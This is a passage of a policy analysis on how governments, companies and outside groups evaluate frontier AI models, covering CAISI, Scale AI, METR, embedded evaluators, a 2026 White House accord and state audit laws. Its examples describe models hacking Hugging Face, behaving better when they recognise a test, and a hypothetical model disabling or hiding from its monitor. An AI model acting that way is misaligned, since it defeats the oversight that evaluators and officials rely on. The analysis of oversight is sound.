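In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale, a San Francisco company, mainly sells data for training AI. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes how the arrangement would work:

1. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would write the test criteria together, covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding.
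2. A developer that wanted its model tested could go to Scale, which would run the tests.
3. The developer would then decide whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad.

Scale promoted this last choice as a way for smaller developers to get a respected test without a formal agreement with the government, and for governments to avoid building as much testing capacity themselves.

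The government approved Scale and helped write the criteria, but the developer decided whether to have a model tested and who saw the results. Scale was therefore closer to a licensed evaluator than a commissioned one, though no licensing law applied.

The deal with Scale is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. US law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not to pay the company. The government therefore had no fee to withhold if it was unhappy with Scale's work, although it could end the partnership.

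Letting developers withhold results could also mislead the government. Suppose ten developers have their models tested, and four of the models give dangerous help. If those four developers withhold their results and the other six share theirs, officials see six safe models and no dangerous ones. Better testing by Scale would not fix this. The government would need to receive every result, or at least know how many tests took place.

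The government has since had a larger part in the partnership. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark (a standard set of test questions). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, as saying that Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

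DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

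These results are useful, but someone in government has to know how far to trust them. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly might be little help to a beginner who cannot purify a chemical, or a great deal of help if the third it gets wrong is unimportant. An uplift study would measure the help more directly. CAISI's scientists could check part of the work by rerunning DualChem on a model they already have, provided they hold the questions and the scoring rules. Scale keeps the questions private, so outside researchers cannot easily check them, as with the European Commission's private tests.

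In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale AI proposes that the government commission such evaluations routinely. Agencies would choose the risks, companies like Scale would build and run the tests, and officials would interpret the results and decide what to do. The findings would go to the government, which would correct the main weakness of the 2025 arrangement. Scale would profit from the proposal and also works for leading AI developers. It says little about how officials would find a mistake in a test that Scale had designed, run and scored.

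### Plans for government review before release

In 2026 the Trump administration considered making much more use of the government's own testers. Anthropic had announced in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security holes in software. This alarmed officials who had until then opposed most AI regulation. Their plans for testing models before release shrank over the following months:

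- In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan such reviews. One option put the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other security offices in charge.
- Later that month, the White House called off the signing of an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump said he worried about slowing American companies in their competition with China.
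- On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker order, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the president, called the shorter period "a game changer" because it would not delay releases.
- In early August, officials said that the detailed framework was finished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

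The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then offer the government such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. These partners may get the model before the public does, so the government's period can end well before public release.

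The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking. Sacks also expected the review to apply only to models that are a large step forward in hacking ability. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, and it gives CAISI no role of its own. The security agencies must consult several officials, including the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director.

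Within these limits, the government has strong control over the testing. Its own agencies write the test and set the threshold, so they do not have to rely on a contractor for the result. Outsiders cannot check the agencies' work, because the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did see a draft of the framework, Constantin reports. But developers may learn little about their own results, since the government need share assessments with them only "as appropriate", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The firm adds that a developer has little means of challenging the NSA's decision about its model.

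The government can also act against a model without this framework. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A government may therefore have capable testers and still make little use of them when it blocks a model.

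In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million. FedScoop says he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources blame a rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling. A separate draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also have CAISI license private auditors.

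Neither H.R. 9363 nor the executive order would require companies to submit models. OpenAI has called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the company's position reflects both real concern and commercial interest, since large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. The administration has instead turned to voluntary promises, including one by six companies to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

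### Limits that contracting out does and does not cause

AISI's main advantage over a government with no testers is that it can check the work it buys. Suppose a contractor reports that Heron, the imaginary model, completed 4 of 20 hacking tasks. A department without testers would probably accept the report, but AISI's staff have tested similar models and expected about 12. They rerun five of the tasks and find that the contractor's software stopped Heron after ten minutes, although the harder tasks take it an hour.

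CAISI also has the expertise to check contractors' work, but it has fewer people to do it. An expert who spends a week rerunning a contractor's test cannot spend that week on a new model. An institute that hires contractors because it is short of staff may therefore lack the people to check their work.

Neither institute could rerun Heron's tasks if the AI company had ended the institute's access. Contracting out can make this problem worse, because a company may trust the institute but object to its contractor. The problem would exist without contractors, though, since a company can refuse a civil servant just as easily.

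| Limit | When the institute runs the test | When it hires a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| The company can refuse access | Yes | Yes, and it may also object to the contractor |
| Politicians can cut the budget or replace the institute's head | Yes | Yes, and the contract may lapse too |
| Nobody has to act on the findings | Yes | Yes |
| Testers can do less than they should without anyone noticing | Sometimes, but managers can watch the work | More easily, especially at a fixed price |
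| The government may have only one supplier to choose from | No | Sometimes, as in the review of AISI's methods |
| The testing organisation also earns money from AI companies | No, though staff may have worked for them | Sometimes, as with Scale |
| Knowledge is lost | When staff leave | When the contract ends, unless staff have learned the methods |

The first three limits come from weak legal powers and politics. Even if the US government canceled all its contracts and hired a hundred more testers, the White House could still stop them from publishing. Ending the companies' right to refuse access would take a law like the EU's AI Act, not more money.

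Contracting out causes or worsens the other limits, and a government can reduce them by changing how it buys. It can invite more bidders, pay a second team to repeat some tests, or exclude firms that work for the company under examination. The original Scale arrangement let developers withhold results from the government, which was also a design choice. A government that commissions a test can require the contractor to deliver every result, if the company's access agreement allows it.

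Public institutes can come to depend on AI companies for more than access to models. Britain's new biosecurity programme, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government is putting in £165 million. The programme's scientists will be civil servants or public researchers, but they will do some of their work with tools the two companies donate.

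## Evaluators invited by AI companies and the White House accord of 2026

AISI and CAISI need a company's consent to test an unreleased model, but they report to a government. Private groups with no such duty do much of the other outside testing of frontier models. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the best known. AI companies invite these groups to test their models, and officials have no say in what the groups test and no right to see the results. In September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with six AI companies that encourages this kind of work, and the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

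### How the invitations began

METR grew out of a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Apollo Research started in London the same year and looks mainly for signs that models deceive people. Transluce, a non-profit that began in 2024, builds tools for studying how models behave.

AI companies invited outside evaluators, though no law required it, because they wanted specialist skills and because a good result from an outsider is more convincing than one from their own staff. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, described three forms of outside work. OpenAI recruited people to look for new risks, asked bodies such as government safety institutes to assess subjects they knew well, and supported independent research.

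*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations that a company permits from those it commissions and pays for. The company controls the terms in both cases. An unpaid evaluator may still have to accept limits on what it reports, and a paid one has a conflict of interest.

### Who pays

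METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. But it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments are almost five times CAISI's funding for 2026, although donors may spread them over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

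Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence takes more than refusing a fee, and that an evaluator also has to ask whether it will lose its business after an unfavourable report.

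### Time, access and publication

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also works for CAISI and the European Commission, has disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

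Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the short notice on the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms.

A short deadline also limits which tests evaluators can run. If the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier examples, gives a laboratory four working days, the laboratory can ask the model a prepared set of virology questions but has no time for an uplift study with 100 volunteers. The company can still truthfully announce that outside experts tested Heron for biological risks.

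Evaluators' access varies by invitation. METR has studied companies' most capable internal models, while other evaluators may get only a finished model shortly before release. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers withhold details of their models.

A company can also require evaluators to accept limits on what they publish in exchange for access. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what a report must include. Companies usually publish a "system card" with each new model, which may mention an outside test but give little detail about how it was done. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites. AEF-1 helps by asking evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, but a company can ignore the standard and look for a less demanding evaluator.

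### Researchers whom nobody invited

Researchers who test a public model uninvited do not have to accept a company's conditions for access. But they may break the model's terms of use by trying to get harmful answers from it, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

"Safe harbour" proposals would protect researchers who test AI models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Legal protection would be a promise by companies, or a rule in law, that nobody will sue them for this work. Technical protection would stop companies from suspending their accounts for it. Many speakers supported both protections at a workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence held in October 2024.

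The speakers borrowed the idea from computer security, where companies often invite outsiders to report bugs and promise not to take legal action against them. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing but need to explicitly include other risks, such as discrimination. Rules written for security might protect a researcher who gets a model to leak passwords but not one who shows that it marks down job applicants from a particular ethnic group.

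Researchers also need to know where to send a finding. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on that model, and that nobody had settled whom to tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a common disclosure process for AI flaws, with a way to decide disputed cases.

A safe harbour has to separate researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. It could require prompt reporting and forbid the use of other people's private data, but somebody would have to judge the hard cases. If the company judges them, it can still punish a critic by deciding that the critic acted in bad faith. A legal safe harbour would be harder for the company to withdraw than a voluntary one.

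The attraction for a government is that more people could check invited evaluators' work. A university group could repeat METR's or SecureBio's tests on the released model and report a different result.

### The promise to let evaluators inside

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened. METR said it took no payment. Its investigation appeared in late August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited the incident as one of two reasons to slow the development of more capable models.

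In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable group and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

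A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which can make tests on finished models less reliable. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Embedding evaluators inside the company would address this weakness, because they could also examine records of what a model did during training and ordinary internal work.

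Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison holds for access, but embedded evaluators at Anthropic, unlike bank supervisors, are not backed by a public authority that receives their findings and can order the company to change.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought, leads the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). Faculty has tested models for several leading AI companies and has worked for governments, including on an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the pandemic.

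Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. In its own announcement, Accenture described the money more broadly as investment in AI safety, so the total may cover more than evaluators' salaries and tools.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. It defended this choice as urgent and said that money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture planned to work for other developers.

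Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they had set up a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Faculty's evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, they could hurt a product that their colleagues at Accenture were selling. NPR noted that neither company's announcement of the evaluation work addressed this possible conflict of interest.

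Accenture has some protection that a small non-profit lacks. It has annual revenue of about $70 billion and thousands of other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees. That makes the sales partnership a bigger threat to its independence than the fees.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded evaluators. Their minimum conditions, listed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on its findings. Accenture's sales partnership appears to violate the condition against other significant business. METR has no such partnership and takes no fee, although the companies can still cut off its access.

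METR was also discussing embedded work at Anthropic, which METR would fund itself. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September and signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed it with him. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of protection:

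1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

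The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the standard is whatever the company intended. Suppose the company behind Heron sets up a monitor designed to catch half of the model's attempts to break into other computers. An auditor who finds that it catches half can report that it works as intended. The auditor's task under the accord does not include judging whether half is enough.

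Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards for their own audits.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. The companies remain responsible for policing themselves, though a later law could make the steps compulsory.

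Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another the firm that designed its controls, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Avani Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but Accenture's position at Anthropic shows that the gap is real.

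Londono (2026) takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He sees the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the signing, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said the researchers had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported.

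Korbak and Balesni gave CNBC a different explanation, saying they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak told the Associated Press that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company had objected to how it was done. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

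OpenAI rejected this account. It said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, remained committed to embedding them and would keep working with independent safety organisations.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher could share something with METR for good safety reasons and still break a company rule. Outsiders have not seen the messages or the investigation, so they cannot tell whether that happened.

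The dispute matters to embedded evaluators whichever account is right. Anthropic lists speaking directly to employees among the advantages of embedding. Employees who are unsure what they may share with an evaluator will probably share less, even if the company never punishes anyone for a permitted conversation. A company could reduce the problem by publishing a rule on what staff may share and by letting the evaluator report any attempt to interfere. Whistleblower laws usually cover reports to public authorities, so they may not protect employees who speak to METR, which is not a public authority.

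### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The White House then published a set of dates on social media, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
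- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The sequence is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. A careful auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but others might agree to a scope and a fee before knowing how much work the standards would require.

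The wording also changed. Under the accord, a company partners with an auditor or evaluator that assesses its controls. The White House statement, quoted by CNA (2026), has companies "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety could be a much larger job than checking whether the company's controls work. It is also unclear whether "hire" covers METR, which does not accept payment from AI companies. A company might count METR's unpaid work towards its promise or decide that it needs a paid auditor too.

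### What the government can do under the accord

The seven questions from the beginning show how little of the arrangement is in the government's hands.

| Question | Under the accord | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The text does not settle this; the company or the evaluator's donors can pay | It pays nothing |
| Who selects the evaluator? | Each company | It has no list of approved evaluators and no veto |
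| Who sets the scope? | Each company designs the controls, and the companies agree on best practices together | It endorsed broad areas of risk and discussed dates |
| Who secures access? | Each company grants it | It has no power to compel access |
| Who receives the full findings? | A committee of the company's board | It sees only what the company chooses to share |
| Who can re-check them? | Anyone the company allows | It has no right to the records or the model |
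| Who can punish bad work? | The company, by ending the arrangement | It has no penalty for the evaluator or the company |

Under the accord, the government does not select or pay evaluators. It has no right to receive their findings, and it cannot sanction an evaluator for poor work or penalise a company for missing a deadline.

The government has powers outside the accord. Earlier in 2026 the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, and the threat of similar action might persuade a company to hand over an audit report. A company that advertised an audit it had never had might also break consumer law. But officials who do not receive the reports may never learn of a problem they should ask about.

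CAISI could help them ask better questions. Eastland reports that some of the groups that might do the audits had already met its staff. Officials may have learned something about the evaluators' methods from those meetings, but CAISI gained no authority over the evaluators' work.

### Why a government might leave evaluators alone

Private groups can move quickly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came out in late August, about when the European Commission was sending its first formal requests for information to AI companies. METR did not have to run a tender or consult member states, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation. A company could have prevented a similar investigation by refusing to cooperate.

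Independent evaluators can also specialise, as Apollo does in deception and SecureBio in biology. A ministry that directed all of this work might concentrate on whichever risk was in the news. Independent groups can keep studying a subject that officials consider unimportant, or report a problem that no official thought to look for. SecureBio, for instance, disclosed that it had only four working days with Astra, although no ministry had asked it to.

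Being outside government also protects these evaluators from politicians. The White House could stop CAISI from publishing its assessments because CAISI is part of the administration, but it has no such authority over METR. If it licensed or funded evaluators, it could threaten to withdraw the licence or the funding.

This protection is limited because companies that want to please the White House can avoid evaluators it dislikes without any official order. Trump officials had long distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

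### The weaknesses of leaving them alone

An evaluator invited by an AI company is independent of the government but depends on the company. Donations reduce that dependence, but the evaluator still needs the company to give it access to an unreleased model.

The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, considers some overlap unavoidable because people with the necessary expertise will probably have met.

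Sacks and others suspect that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, while the officials worry that ties to effective altruism make evaluators too hostile to AI development. Both concerns could apply to the same group, because people who share friends and expectations about the future can be strict about the risks they all fear and still miss the ones they seldom discuss.

Kalkar and colleagues see this kind of bias in plans for independent evaluation, which focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. The same model may also screen job applicants or help run a hospital, and testing whether it can make a virus will not show how it treats the applicants. More funding for the existing groups would pay for more testing but might not widen the range of subjects tested.

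Finally, a tolerated evaluator usually has no duty to tell the government what it finds. Suppose an invited group finds that Heron can disable the software that monitors it. The group tells the company, which promises a fix and asks the group to keep the problem secret until the fix is ready. If the group agreed to confidentiality in exchange for access, it may have to choose between breaking a contract and leaving officials uninformed. A duty to report dangerous findings would remove that choice, but companies might then invite fewer evaluators unless the law also required them to let evaluators in.

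### Endorsement and control

The president's endorsement still helps, because it makes outside evaluation respectable in an administration that had distrusted it. Because the accord has signatures and dates, journalists, customers and shareholders can also check whether companies are keeping to it. If Meta has no auditor on 1 January, for example, its executives will have to explain why.

But a company could keep the promise while the White House learns almost nothing. Suppose Heron's developer hires an auditor on 30 December. In March the auditor tells the board committee that the company's monitor misses most of Heron's attempts to hide its activity. The committee decides to postpone the repair until after the next release. By then the company has met every published deadline, and the White House may not know that the monitor failed.

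A government with control over the auditor could have required it to send the report to CAISI, whose staff could rerun a sample of the tests. In February, after a similar incident at another company, the government could also have told the auditor to examine hidden activity first. If the report was careless, the government could have barred the auditor from further work. Each step would require a contract, a law or other binding agreement.

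Some of the companies want binding rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that AI legislation require embedded evaluators, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits.

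## State laws on independent evaluators: California, Connecticut and Illinois

Three US states passed laws on independent AI evaluators in 2026. California will approve evaluators but does not require any company to hire one. Connecticut will approve up to five, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as evidence in some lawsuits. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to have an audit every year, but no public body approves the auditors. In all three states the company chooses its own evaluator.

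### What California asks of evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designating IVOs, and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, by 1 January 2028 (bill text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets no date for the first designation.

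An applicant will have to show its qualifications, describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and provide documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether the companies it assesses have any control over its conclusions. Those companies may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The evaluator may still hope that a favourable report will bring repeat business.

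The procedures for suspension must take into account false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. But the agency will not routinely see much of the work where these faults would appear. Each IVO sends the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application. The report need not include audit results, and the IVO can redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or security.

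AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a group that only measures a model's hacking ability may not have to register.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must list its certifications and the California laws it audits under, describe its services in up to 500 words, and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure names the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. AB 1405 does not require applicants to take an exam or complete a trial audit.

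Registered auditors must also follow independence rules. They cannot audit a system they designed, or assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. People working on an audit cannot discuss a job with the company until the audit is over. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

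The auditor gives the company a report containing its results, the evidence for them and a list of anything it could not assess because of limited access. The auditor must keep this material for at least ten years. The state does not automatically get a copy. If someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. It can then refer the case to the attorney general or remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond.

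Suppose an auditor approves the safety controls on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier examples, without testing them. An investigator who opened the auditor's files three years later could see that it had run no tests, but someone would have to complain first. The company has no reason to object to a lenient audit, and outsiders may never see the report. The complaint would most likely come from one of the auditor's own employees, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report them.

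Licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

### How SB 813 changed

Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, proposed and promoted the bill. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

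In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff showed how far this protection went. If a company put certified self-driving software in its vehicles despite noticing serious faults, and one of those vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued either the company or the software's developer. Staff also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

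Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, could qualify as certifiers. It was therefore promoting rules for a market it hoped to enter. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier and did not allow changes to an applicant's plan.

The opponents had different complaints. The Consumer Attorneys of California and a coalition of children's and technology groups objected to the legal protection. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established international standards bodies. The 21 individual supporters, including academics, argued that independent experts could keep up with AI better than a traditional agency.

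The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later amendments also removed the presumption, renamed the certifiers IVOs and had a new state commission designate them. TechNet remained opposed, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes its new complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because companies had less reason to pay for verification without the legal protection.

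By June 2026 the plan was for a seven-member commission that would write minimum standards for obeying state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to do better. Supporters now included Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. The consumer lawyers were no longer among the opponents listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, from health care to transport.

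Legislators then dropped the commission and its two sets of standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed this version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

These changes protected injured people's right to sue but reduced the state's control over how auditing is done. The commission would have published the standards that auditors applied, whereas the agency mainly approves organisations, which propose their own methods. The agency must, however, convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

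SB 813 retains only a small part of the original legal reward. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so a company may get the same benefit from an auditor without the designation.

### Connecticut's reward in court

Connecticut's HB 5222 became law as Public Act 26-100. From 1 October 2027 the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme that ends on 31 March 2031.

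Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and chooses the measurements and targets. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. This gives applicants a larger role than Fathom suggested when it welcomed the programme as one in which IVOs check AI products against standards set by the state.

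For example, an applicant might propose a target that a home-repair chatbot give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations without dangerous advice to be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot met the target. An official who did not know this might approve a plan to test only 500 conversations.

A company whose model passes can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved for that IVO. For example, if a user of the repair chatbot follows its advice and is hurt, the company can show the court that an IVO verified the chatbot against physical injury, but a verification that covered only data privacy would not count. The user can argue that the IVO's tests were poor.

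The company cannot use the verification if the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, so an IVO's mistake does not weaken the state's own enforcement. A company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

This reward may be worth little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful safety standards. If Connecticut's courts take the same view, the law mainly makes companies more certain that a judge will admit the evidence. A stronger reward would attract more companies, but people hurt by a wrongly verified product would find it harder to win compensation.

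The department has more power over IVOs than California's agency does. IVOs must share data with it and submit a yearly report, both in a form the commissioner chooses, so the department could ask for detailed test results. It can also suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, if a model it verified causes harm that exposes a serious weakness in the process, or if its participation is no longer in the public interest.

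But the department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it has no dedicated money for experts to examine the data. It must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the start, when few companies may have completed a verification. The evaluation must consider whether Connecticut and other states should recognise each other's schemes. Mutual recognition could address TechNet's complaint that companies will face conflicting state rules.

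### Illinois's compulsory audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill, SB 315. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

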